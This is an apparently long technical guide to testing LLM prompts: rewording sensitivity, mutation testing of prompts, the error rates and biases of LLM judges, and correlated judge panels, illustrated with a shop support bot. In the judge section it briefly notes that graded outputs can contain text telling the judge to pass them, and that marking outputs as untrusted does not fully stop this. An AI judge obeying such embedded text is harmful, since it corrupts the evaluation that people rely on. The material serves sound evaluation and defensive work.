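A tester can separate the two causes by saving one set of outputs and grading it by exact match, with a model judge, and with people who do not know which wording produced each output. Since all the graders see the same text, any disagreement between them must come from the grading. The tester should also rerun the original prompt to measure random variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge can disagree with itself on an identical prompt, so the tester should rerun the judge as well.

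Suppose all three methods give 90% under the original wording. The results after a rewording suggest different causes:

| Exact match | Model judge | People | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 90% | The answers are as good as before but have a different form |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The rewording made the answers worse |
| 60% | 85% | 60% | The answers got worse, and the judge missed most of the new errors |
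| 60% | 75% | 75% | Half the drop comes from worse answers and half from their form |

Human graders must know what the application needs, including the output format. The tester should compare the results case by case as well as on average.

Hua and colleagues came close to this design on NarrativeQA and MATH, where both automatic methods graded written replies and people graded a sample. Their students each graded 3,600 short answers in about six hours. At that pace, one person could grade 50 cases under four wordings in about 20 minutes. Checking customer messages for leaked account data would take longer.

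### Are newer models less sensitive?

The strongest recent models rarely lose marks for badly formatted replies. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, scores any misformatted reply as zero. Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 gave no misformatted replies in 1,490 attempts each. Kimi K3 gave them in 4.2% of attempts and GLM 5.2 in 12.1%, so formatting still affects how those two models compare with the rest.

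Forcing a model to answer in a fixed format avoids such failures but can change its performance. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models without written reasoning, found that a fixed format lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 and slightly raised its scores on two other tasks.

Strong models also score consistently across prompts on some reasoning tests. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts: the question alone, detailed instructions with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Ku could show that the prompts were equivalent to within 2 points for both models, but not for two much smaller ones. Near-perfect accuracy helps, since a model that gets almost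 everything right has few answers left to change.

Typos still make recent models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors lowered the average accuracy of GPT-4o (2024) by 8.0 points across four benchmarks. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, lost 9.3 points in standard mode and 14.7 in thinking mode. The GPT-4o tests used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between 8.0 and 9.3 means little, but the results show no sign of improvement. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and also found that typos did the most damage at its high-intensity settings, though larger models kept more of their accuracy.

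A model that does well on clean text may still handle typos badly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 open models at identifying what a user wants. Typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in the least affected model and by nearly nine times as much in the model that was most accurate on clean text. The study used only one random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

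Paraphrasing can still change answers to factual questions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reworded questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. Depending on the benchmark and setting, 5% to 10% of the answers were wrong after one paraphrase, and 12% to 26% were wrong for at least one of five paraphrases. Some of these errors might also have appeared if the questions had been rerun without rewording.

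None of these studies of newer models reports grading the same outputs by exact match, by an LLM judge and by people, so part of the remaining losses may still come from scoring. For a business using a recent model, testing misspelled customer messages is probably a better use of time than testing more changes to the system prompt's punctuation.

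## Would the tests notice if the prompt got worse?

A mutation that makes the prompt worse, such as deleting the account-data rule, should make at least one test fail. If every test still passes, the tests would also miss an accidental deletion of that rule.

### How programmers test their tests

Richard Lipton proposed the idea for ordinary programs in a class paper in 1971. A tool makes one small change to a program's code, reruns the tests and records whether any fail. It then restores the code and tries a different change. Suppose the shop's older, conventional software approved refunds under the condition `days <= 30`, and the tool changes this to `days < 30`. A test with an order that arrived 12 days ago passes either way. Only a test with an order that arrived exactly 30 days ago detects the change.

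The mutation score is

mutants detected / mutants that could be detected.

The denominator should leave out equivalent mutants, which behave like the original on every input. If the software counts whole days, `days < 31` is equivalent to `days <= 30`, and no test can tell them apart. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent, and no general procedure can identify all of them.

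*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) describes the usual aim of testing as finding a finite set of inputs on which only a correct program, or a "pathological" one, gives all the right answers. Mutation testing rules out only programs that differ from the original by a small fault. It therefore relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests that detect small faults also detect most complex ones.

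*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this assumption on 357 real faults from five Java programs. The study compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed the fault. For 73% of the faults, the tests that included it also detected more mutants. For another 17%, no obvious kind of small edit could have stood in for the real fault. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) found a similar share at Google. For 1,043 of 1,502 high-priority bugs (70%), the faulty code had a mutant that the existing tests missed but the tests added with the fix caught.

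Evidence for the score is weaker, because a larger test suite tends to detect more mutants and more real faults simply by being larger. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research on a large set of programs that found a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults when suite size was fixed. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports the same for most comparisons of model-written tests. The exception was a comparison between models, where average mutation score and bug detection had a correlation of about 0.70 for suites of three or five tests. The score may therefore help show which model writes better tests, but it is a poor guide for choosing among suites from the same model.

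### Damaging the refund rule

muteval first runs the test suite on the original prompt and gives no score unless the original passes. Without this step, a test that always fails would appear to detect every mutant. The tool then damages the prompt, the retrieved documents, the outputs of other software (tools) or the choice of model, one change at a time, and reruns the suite on each version. It finishes with a list of survivors and a suggested test for each. *llm-mutation*, a smaller tool, works only on the prompt and has six fixed operators, such as removing a requirement or swapping "concise" for "comprehensive".

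tianpan.co's *Prompt Mutation Testing* recommends making four mutants of every instruction, by deleting it, reversing it, weakening it and moving it to the other end of the prompt. A prompt with 40 instructions then has 160 mutants. The table applies these changes to the shop's refund rule, along with a fifth that alters the number. The suite contains two refund cases, for kettles delivered 12 and 45 days ago.

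| Change | Refund rule in the mutant | 12 days (should be "refund") | 45 days (should be "decline") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | Probably refund | Depends on the model |
| Negation | Offer a refund only if the order did not arrive within the last 30 days; otherwise decline. | Decline | Refund |
| Weakening | Try to offer a refund only if the order arrived within the last 30 days; otherwise decline. | Refund | Probably decline, unless the customer pleads |
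| Different number | Offer a refund only if the order arrived within the last 40 days; otherwise decline. | Refund | Decline |
| Relocation | Original wording, at the end of the prompt | Refund | Decline |

Both cases detect the negation, but neither detects the 40-day limit. The developer could change the limit to any number from 12 to 44 without failing a test. If cases at 29 and 32 days were added, only limits of 29, 30 and 31 would pass.

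Relocation is a meaning-preserving change, so a mutant that survives it does not reveal a gap in the tests.

Damaging the order record instead checks whether the tests notice wrong data. If a tool swaps the kettle's record for one showing delivery 45 days ago, a bot that follows its instructions will decline, and the test that expects a refund will fail. That failure is a good sign, because it shows that the expected answer doesn't come from the damaged record. But if the substitute order arrived 20 days ago, the decision will still be "refund", and only an assertion about the product or order number can detect the swap. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) notes that whether such a change affects the meaning depends heavily on the operator's settings, so its procedure includes a model judge that checks whether the evidence needed for the answer is still there.

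### Is the score 33% or 70%?

In the sample run from muteval's documentation, the tests detected 7 of 21 mutants, a mutation score of 33% with a 95% interval of 17% to 55%. Three more mutants changed the output without failing a test. The other 11, which the tool calls inert, did not change the output. Leaving out the inert mutants gives an "effective score" of 7 out of 10, or 70%, with an interval of 40% to 89%.

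The tests detected a third of all the mutants, which are the damaged versions of the prompt that the tool made, and 70% of the mutants that changed an output the tests examined. A developer who quotes only the 70% leaves out more than half of the mutants, some of which may be harmful.

The 40-day refund limit, for example, changes no decision when the test orders are at 12 and 45 days, so a tool that compares decisions will classify it as inert. The effective score then excludes it, even though it would cost the shop money on every order returned between day 31 and day 40.

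The effective score can also fall when the tests improve. Suppose the developer of the sample suite adds inputs that make four of the 11 inert mutants change the output, but the existing assertions miss all four changes. The effective score drops from 7/10 to 7/14, or 50%, while the score over all mutants stays at 33%. The suite still detects the same seven mutants, and the new inputs have exposed four gaps that the earlier calculation left out.

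Ordinary software has the same problem. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, leaving out mutants in code that no test reached raised one score from 26% to 41%. The paper reports both figures, which is good practice when testing prompts too.

As with reworded test cases, the intervals may also be too narrow, because several mutants can damage the same sentence. Petrović and colleagues found that most mutants of the same line of code have the same result.

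*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) uses a better way to decide which mutants to exclude. A model receives a description of a fault, such as skipping an identity check, and rewrites the prompt to produce it. A separate input, called an activation probe, then checks whether the rewritten prompt behaves differently. Because the probe is not part of the test suite, it can trigger a fault that the suite's inputs do not, and the mutant then stays in the denominator as a survivor. For example, a probe with a 35-day-old order would expose the shop's 40-day limit.

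In Rehan's experiments, 87% of the intended faults took effect. The score excludes the rest after five failed attempts. Rehan warns that this may make the tests look better than they are if some of the excluded faults were real blind spots.

### Why did the mutant survive?

Suppose the developer deletes the account-data rule and all the tests pass. There are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response:

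| Explanation | What happened after the deletion | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The assertions have a gap | The bot revealed an address, and no assertion checked for one | Add an assertion |
| The inputs never triggered the rule | No test customer gave the bot a reason to mention account data | Add inputs that do |
| The instruction had no effect | A customer asked for the address on file, and the bot withheld it anyway | Repeat the test, then consider whether the rule is needed |

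Comparing outputs can reveal a gap in the assertions, but an unchanged output fits either of the other two explanations. To tell those apart, the developer needs inputs that would probably lead the bot to break the rule if the rule weren't there. tianpan.co suggests writing five to ten for each instruction. For the account-data rule, one customer could ask the bot to confirm the delivery address, and another could ask which card the shop will refund. Rehan also puts unique made-up values in the test data so a text search can find a leak.

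*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes an instruction that seemed to have no effect. The prompt contained an arithmetic problem and an instruction to report a smaller number than the model had calculated. The model gave the correct answer, 1, in five runs with the instruction and in five runs without it.

Five unchanged answers are weak evidence that the instruction has no effect, because the 95% Wilson interval for the share of changed answers runs from 0% to 43%. The same instruction appeared to have an effect in a version of the prompt without the requirement to convert units. There the model usually answered 60, but in one run it followed the instruction to go lower and answered 30. An instruction that does nothing today may therefore start to have an effect after an edit elsewhere in the prompt, and presumably after a change of model.

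Conversation length can matter too. According to tianpan.co, a model may follow a rule in the first few turns and neglect it later, so a suite of single-message tests can miss the rule's effect. The developer might reasonably accept that risk and delete an instruction about tone, but the account-data rule is only one sentence long, so keeping it adds almost nothing to the prompt.

### When chance detects a mutant

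A mutant counts as detected if a test fails, but tests of language models sometimes fail by chance. Suppose each of the shop's 50 cases fails in 2% of runs with the original prompt. The chance of at least one failure in a single run of the suite is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

A mutant that behaved exactly like the original would then count as detected nearly two times out of three. If the developer runs each case three times and counts a failure only when at least two runs fail, the chance of this false detection falls to about 6%.

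muteval can repeat runs and take the majority result, and it holds the original prompt to the same rule. If a test fails on an output that the original prompt also produces, the tool classifies the detection as noise. A model judge that wrongly fails 2% of good outputs would inflate the score in the same way as random failures. A judge that overlooks leaks would lower it, by turning mutants that the tests should have detected into survivors.

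*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, defines detection much more broadly. It counts a mutant as detected if the overall verdict changes, or if the pass rate or the distribution of outputs changes significantly. Under the last criterion, a mutant that only makes the bot's messages longer could count as detected even if every assertion still passes. The score then depends partly on how strongly the model reacts to damage, not only on how good the tests are. *AgentAssay* also includes synonyms and reordered instructions among its mutants, whereas muteval leaves such changes out of its score. The two frameworks' scores are therefore not comparable.

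### Faults that the operators don't produce

Real prompt faults can look quite different from deleted or reversed rules. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from April 2026. To make its programming assistant less wordy, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests before the release showed no regression. Engineers investigating users' complaints later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the line included, and the company withdrew it four days after its release.

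The fault was an added sentence. None of muteval's prompt operators adds an instruction, so a suite could detect every prompt mutant and still miss a harmful addition. The drop was also only 3%, which in a suite of 50 cases is one or two extra failures and would be hard to distinguish from random variation. Deleting a whole rule is usually a much bigger change, so tests that detect the deletion may still miss a decline this small.

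Developers can add their own operators to muteval. The shop's developer could write one that inserts plausible but harmful requests, such as "Keep every message under ten words". They could then check whether any test fails when the bot stops explaining why it declined a refund.

The difficulty of the mutants also affects the score. Kiele and colleagues gave models short programs and their basic tests, and asked them to add faults that those tests would miss. On two sets of programming problems, 88% and 79% of the mutants passed the basic tests but failed a much larger set of tests. For a conventional tool that edits code by fixed rules, the figures were 4% and 6%. The same basic tests would therefore have a far lower mutation score against the model-written faults. The study used programs rather than prompts, but llm-mutation also uses fixed rules, and a high score against its mutants may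 mostly mean that they were easy to detect.

Mutation also can't reveal a requirement that the prompt never contained. If the developer has mistyped the 14-day refund policy as 30 days, adding tests until every mutant fails would only produce tests that enforce the mistake. As Petrović and colleagues put it, the method assesses "whether an algorithm is correctly implemented but not whether the correct algorithm is implemented". Rehan takes the list of faults from a product specification, which can cover requirements missing from the prompt, but only if someone thought of them and wrote them down.

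### Does a high score predict fewer real regressions?

For prompts, there seems to be no independent evidence that a high score means a test suite will catch real faults. muteval's developers ran an experiment in four domains, including a support bot and a system that answers questions about company policy. The score rose from 0% with no tests to 100% with tests for everything. This shows that the score responds to missing tests for the kinds of damage the tool creates, but not that a high-scoring suite would have caught a fault like Anthropic's.

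Bhardwaj derives a lower limit on the chance of detecting a real regression,

P(detection) ≥ τ(1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)),

where τ is the mutation score, δ is the size of the regression's effect on behaviour, and δ₀ is a scale set by the average effect of one mutation. If the score is 80% and δ equals δ₀, the limit is 0.8 × 0.63 = 51%. But the derivation assumes the coupling effect, which Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has validated at scale for changes to prompts and tools.

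Results from Rehan's system give some reason for doubt. One model writes tests from a specification, and another edits the prompt until it passes the visible tests, while the rest stay hidden. In the seven successful runs with revised specifications, the visible tests detected every mutant that counted towards the score. Yet the prompts that passed them failed an average of 22% of the hidden tests. Some hidden tests may have been wrong, since a model wrote them too, and editing could have fitted the prompts too closely to the visible tests. Even so, faulty prompts passed tests that had a perfect mutation score.

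The scores are also based on very few mutants. Rehan's specifications list six or seven faults each, and detecting all seven gives a 95% Wilson interval of 65% to 100%. *llm-mutation* labels scores from "dangerous" (below 60%) to "strong" (90% or more) and recommends at least 80% for a deployment check. Its example suite detects five of seven mutants, or 71%, which the tool labels "marginal". The interval for that result is 36% to 92%, which overlaps all five of the tool's labels. The project's documentation gives no evidence for the boundaries between them.

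The list of surviving mutants is more useful than the mutation score. Petrović and colleagues explain that Google doesn't calculate mutation scores for its developers, partly because a score is hard to act on. Instead, its system shows developers a few surviving mutants while they review a code change, and they decide which ones to write tests for. The more often the system showed developers mutants in a file, the fewer of that file's later mutants survived.

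A company that has recorded faults in its own prompts can get more direct evidence. It can put each fault back into the prompt and run the tests that existed before the fault was discovered. Using today's tests would make the test suite look better than it was, because someone probably added a test for each fault after finding it.

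## How reliable is a language model as the grader?

The shop uses a model judge to check messages for leaked account data. The judge sometimes passes a leak (a miss) and sometimes fails a harmless message (a false alarm). When leaks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them.

### From an output to a verdict

The judge has its own prompt, which contains a rubric (the grading criteria), the output and sometimes a reference answer. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* recommends including a reference answer when the developer knows the truth, because the judge then only has to check whether the output is consistent with it. For the account-data check, the judge also needs the order record. Without it, the judge could mistake the shop's returns address for the customer's home address.

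The judge should reply with the JSON verdict described earlier, but some replies can't be parsed, for instance because its reasoning contains draft JSON. Promptfoo counts these as failed checks, even when the check has the "not-" prefix, which normally turns a fail into a pass. That is sensible for a tool that blocks deployments, but it mixes the grader's faults with the bot's. If 3 of 100 verdicts can't be parsed, a perfect bot gets a pass rate of 97%. The developer should count parsing failures separately, and can prevent most of them by forcing the judge to follow a strict JSON schema.

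The graded output can also contain text that tells the judge to pass it. Promptfoo recommends telling the judge to treat the output as untrusted, but warns that this doesn't make the judge secure.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a share f of the bot's messages really leak account data. The judge flags a share d of the leaks (its detection rate) and a share a of the harmless messages (its false-alarm rate). The tool then reports

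observed failure rate = f × d + (1 − f) × a.

Suppose 2% of 1,000 messages leak (f), and the judge flags 90% of the leaks (d) and 5% of the harmless messages (a). It then flags 18 of the 20 leaks and 49 of the 980 harmless messages. The tool reports 67 failures, or 6.7%, but only 18 of the 67 (27%) are real leaks.

Improvements are also hard to see. If a better prompt cuts the real leak rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%, because nearly all the remaining reported leaks are false positives.

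The reported failure rate can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the error depends on how common failures are. For this judge, the tool overstates the failure rate when fewer than a third of messages leak and understates it when more do.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

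f = (observed rate − a) / (d − a).

Here (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true failure rate. To estimate d and a, people label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developer counts how often the judge flagged the failures and how often it flagged the good outputs. Lee and colleagues take this correction from a 1978 method for medical screening tests.

The estimates of d and a are uncertain too. If n is the number of outputs the judge graded, p the observed failure rate, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of good and failed outputs that people labelled, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

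√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + f² d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − a).

With 1,000 graded outputs and 100 labels of each kind, this comes to 2.7 percentage points. The corrected rate is 2%, with an interval from 0% to about 7%, which is too wide to be very useful. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the middle term, the false-alarm rate, so extra labels should mostly go to good outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

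When failures are this rare, it may be easier to have a person read all 67 alarms. If 18 are real and the judge detects 90% of leaks, the estimated leak rate is 18/(0.9 × 1,000) = 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 points. This estimate does not depend on the false-alarm rate, but the developer still needs some labelled leaks to estimate the detection rate, and may have to write them because real ones are scarce.

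The correction can also produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero, because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items.

The correction also fails when the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. Suppose two versions of the support prompt both leak in 2% of messages, but one writes longer messages, which raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. The tool reports 6.7% and 9.6%. If the developer corrects both with the 5% rate, the results are 2% and 5.5%, so the correction widens the false gap from 2.9 to 3.5 percentage points.

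Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts as judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated difference close to zero, with an interval extending more than 50 points in each direction.

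The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, so a judge that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The difference was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error, so Fiedler recommends reporting the difference for each model and drawing weaker conclusions when it is low. A newer method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

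### Agreement beyond chance

Developers often validate a judge by how often it agrees with people, but a useless judge can score well on this measure when failures are rare. If 2% of messages leak, a judge that passes every message agrees with people on 98% of them, while the judge in the example agrees on only 94.9%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person gave their usual shares of passes and failures at random. For the example judge, pₑ is 0.02 × 0.067 + 0.98 × 0.933 = 0.916, so κ = (0.949 − 0.916)/(1 − 0.916) = 0.40.

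| Judge | Share of messages that leak | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 2% | 98.0% | 0 |
| Detects 90%, with 5% false alarms | 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 |
| Detects 90%, with 5% false alarms | 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 |

The last two rows describe the same judge, so a kappa measured on a balanced set of examples doesn't apply when failures are rare. The detection and false-alarm rates are easier to reuse, as long as the outputs are similar.

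*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 language-model judges with human labels on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Chance probably explains only part of that gap. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, but judges with that agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Ties may also contribute, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people rated as ties and kappa apparently includes them.

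A judge's good result on one benchmark is also weak evidence of how it will do on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. The shop therefore needs labels for its own outputs.

### When the judge's own prompt changes

A judge is also a model with a prompt, so its verdicts can be sensitive to wording. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 12 datasets and five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Kimi-K2.5. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each judge prompt, such as replacing "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend". People reviewed the rewordings, and three annotators rated how far each pair of prompts asked for the same evaluation. The average rating was 76 out of 100, so a few rewordings may have changed the task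 slightly.

Five runs of an unchanged prompt at near-zero temperature gave a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 when averaged from its table of tasks. People who graded with the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

The effect varied between tasks. Kappa averaged 0.69 when the judge checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, and 0.28 when it rated open-ended quality on a ten-point scale. The account-data check is closer to the first task. Changing the wording could also change which system appeared best. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models, 43% of rank positions changed between wordings on factual questions, but none changed on one set of dialogues.

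On three datasets with human scores, averaging the scores from the five wordings gave a correlation of 0.54 or 0.55 with the human scores, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Keeping a score only if more than half of the wordings agreed on it raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63. But on tasks with a rating scale, 41% of cases had no such majority, so some of that gain probably comes from dropping the difficult cases. A developer could have a person grade those cases.

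Subasic and colleagues did not compare this with running one wording five times, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on using different wordings. They also found that on yes/no tasks the original wording matched the consensus in about 95% of cases, but after correction for chance agreement, yes/no verdicts were no steadier than ratings. They tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.1, agreed with GPT-4o, but not whether it agreed with itself when the prompt was reworded, so their test doesn't show how sensitive current judges are to wording.

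### Is a more elaborate grader more accurate?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of grading with a model. The simplest sends the model the whole rubric and the output in one call. Another has a model rewrite the rubric first, a third checks each item on a list in a separate call, a fourth splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and the fifth uses a program called DSPy to search for a better grading prompt.

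They measured the average distance from expert grades as a share of the grading scale. An error of 0.134 on essays graded from 1 to 6 therefore means about two-thirds of a point. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Method | Student essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rubric, one call | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
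| Separate call for each item | Not tested | Not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DSPy prompt search | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or close to best throughout. On harmful requests, all five models using it were 21 to 25 points closer to the experts than Prometheus, an older model trained for grading. On the essays, GPT-4.1 also did slightly better than three people without specialist training. Its lead on the biology answers was not statistically significant once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders. They estimate the model cost less than a thousandth as much as those people.

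The weaker results may be due to how these methods were implemented. On harmful requests, four of the five models had almost identical errors with the rewritten rubric (0.436 or 0.437), which suggests that the rewriting introduced a fault that affected all four. DSPy was tuned on artificial examples, and Dev and colleagues suspect that it fitted them too closely. The models in the study are also old now, and none of them is a reasoning model.

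Promptfoo recommends splitting a complicated rubric into separate pass/fail checks. For the shop's bot, separate checks show whether it broke the format, refund or account-data rule. This is consistent with RAND's result because the shop's rules are separate requirements, while RAND's sub-criteria were parts of a single grade. Separate checks may also help small judges. Checking the biology items one at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, though it slightly increased GPT-4.1's.

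### Order, length and family resemblance

A judge's choice between two answers can depend on their order. In Norman and colleagues' tests, order made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Qwen 3 8B favored one position about 69% of the time. The problem has shrunk in newer models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

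A grader's order bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little order bias in Norman and colleagues' tests on chatbot answers. But when it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 87% of those it chose whichever summary came second both times.

A developer can run each comparison in both orders and distrust the verdicts that flip. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that flipped were right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, while verdicts that stayed the same were right 60% to 69% of the time. Order bias doesn't affect a check that grades one message at a time, such as the shop's account-data check.

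Length can affect both kinds of grading, but the direction of the bias varies by judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and found that two Gemini models and Llama tended to prefer the longer version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they used ordinary answers. Longer ordinary answers often contain more useful information, so deliberate padding isolates the bias better.

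Some developers are replacing judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight and found them 37 times cheaper and more consistent than the 2026 judges, but more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

Judges also tend to favor their own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Even when a judge favors its own wrong answer, the reason may be that it can't solve the problem and would prefer the same mistake from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favors its own wrong answer with how often it favors an equally weak answer from another model.

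*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge's ranking of a medical answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than the other models did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to favor the style or content of their own answers rather than their own names. The bias was about as large for answers from the judge's model family, although that calculation included the judge's own answers.

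The shop can reduce this risk by choosing a judge from a different company than the bot's model. Promptfoo gives similar advice.

### Why three judges are rarely worth three votes

Suppose three judges each detect 90% of leaks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages, and the tool counts a message as a failure when at least two judges flag it. If their errors are independent, the majority detects 97% of leaks and flags 0.7% of harmless messages, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 27% to 73%. If the judges all make the same errors, that share stays at 27%.

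Real judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The design effect, which reduced 20 rewordings of a test case to a few independent ones, applies to judges too. Dividing the number of judges by it gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4, so the three judges are about as informative as 1.4 independent ones.

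In the shop's example, that correlation would arise, for instance, if all three judges shared a verdict 56% of the time and judged independently otherwise. The proportion of alarms that are real would then rise only to 38%.

Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same one. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone, so more independent votes don't guarantee more accurate verdicts.

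Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and the majority human answer counted as correct. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

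Errors that the judging models share can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers, with ten models judging each pair. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent observations, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict can smooth out changes between runs, but it can't remove a bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges changed some verdicts on identical reruns at temperature 0. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most repeatable judges but also among the most sensitive to order.

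### How much human labelling is enough?

Promptfoo recommends refining the judge's rubric on 30 to 50 labelled examples until the judge agrees with people's labels on more than 90% of them. The developer then checks the judge on examples that weren't used in the refinement. This catches a badly written rubric, but it is a weak test of a judge that looks for rare failures.

Suppose the shop labels 25 leaking messages and 25 harmless ones, and the judge classifies about 90% of each correctly. If 2% of the bot's messages leak, a judge with those error rates reports a failure rate of 11.6%, and only 16% of the messages it flags actually leak. Even if the judge flags none of the 25 harmless messages, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 13%. The shop should label many more harmless messages, particularly ones that resemble leaks, such as those with a returns address or an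 order number.

The labels remain useful after the first check, because a provider's update can change the judge even when the shop's prompt, bot and tests stay the same. Promptfoo therefore recommends fixing the judge's version where possible and rerunning the judge on the separate examples every week.

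## What does a passed check in a deployment pipeline show?

A gate is an automatic rule that blocks a deployment when a score, such as a pass rate, is too low. It turns that score into a yes or no, so random variation and grading errors can block a good change or release a bad one.

### From an edit to an exit code

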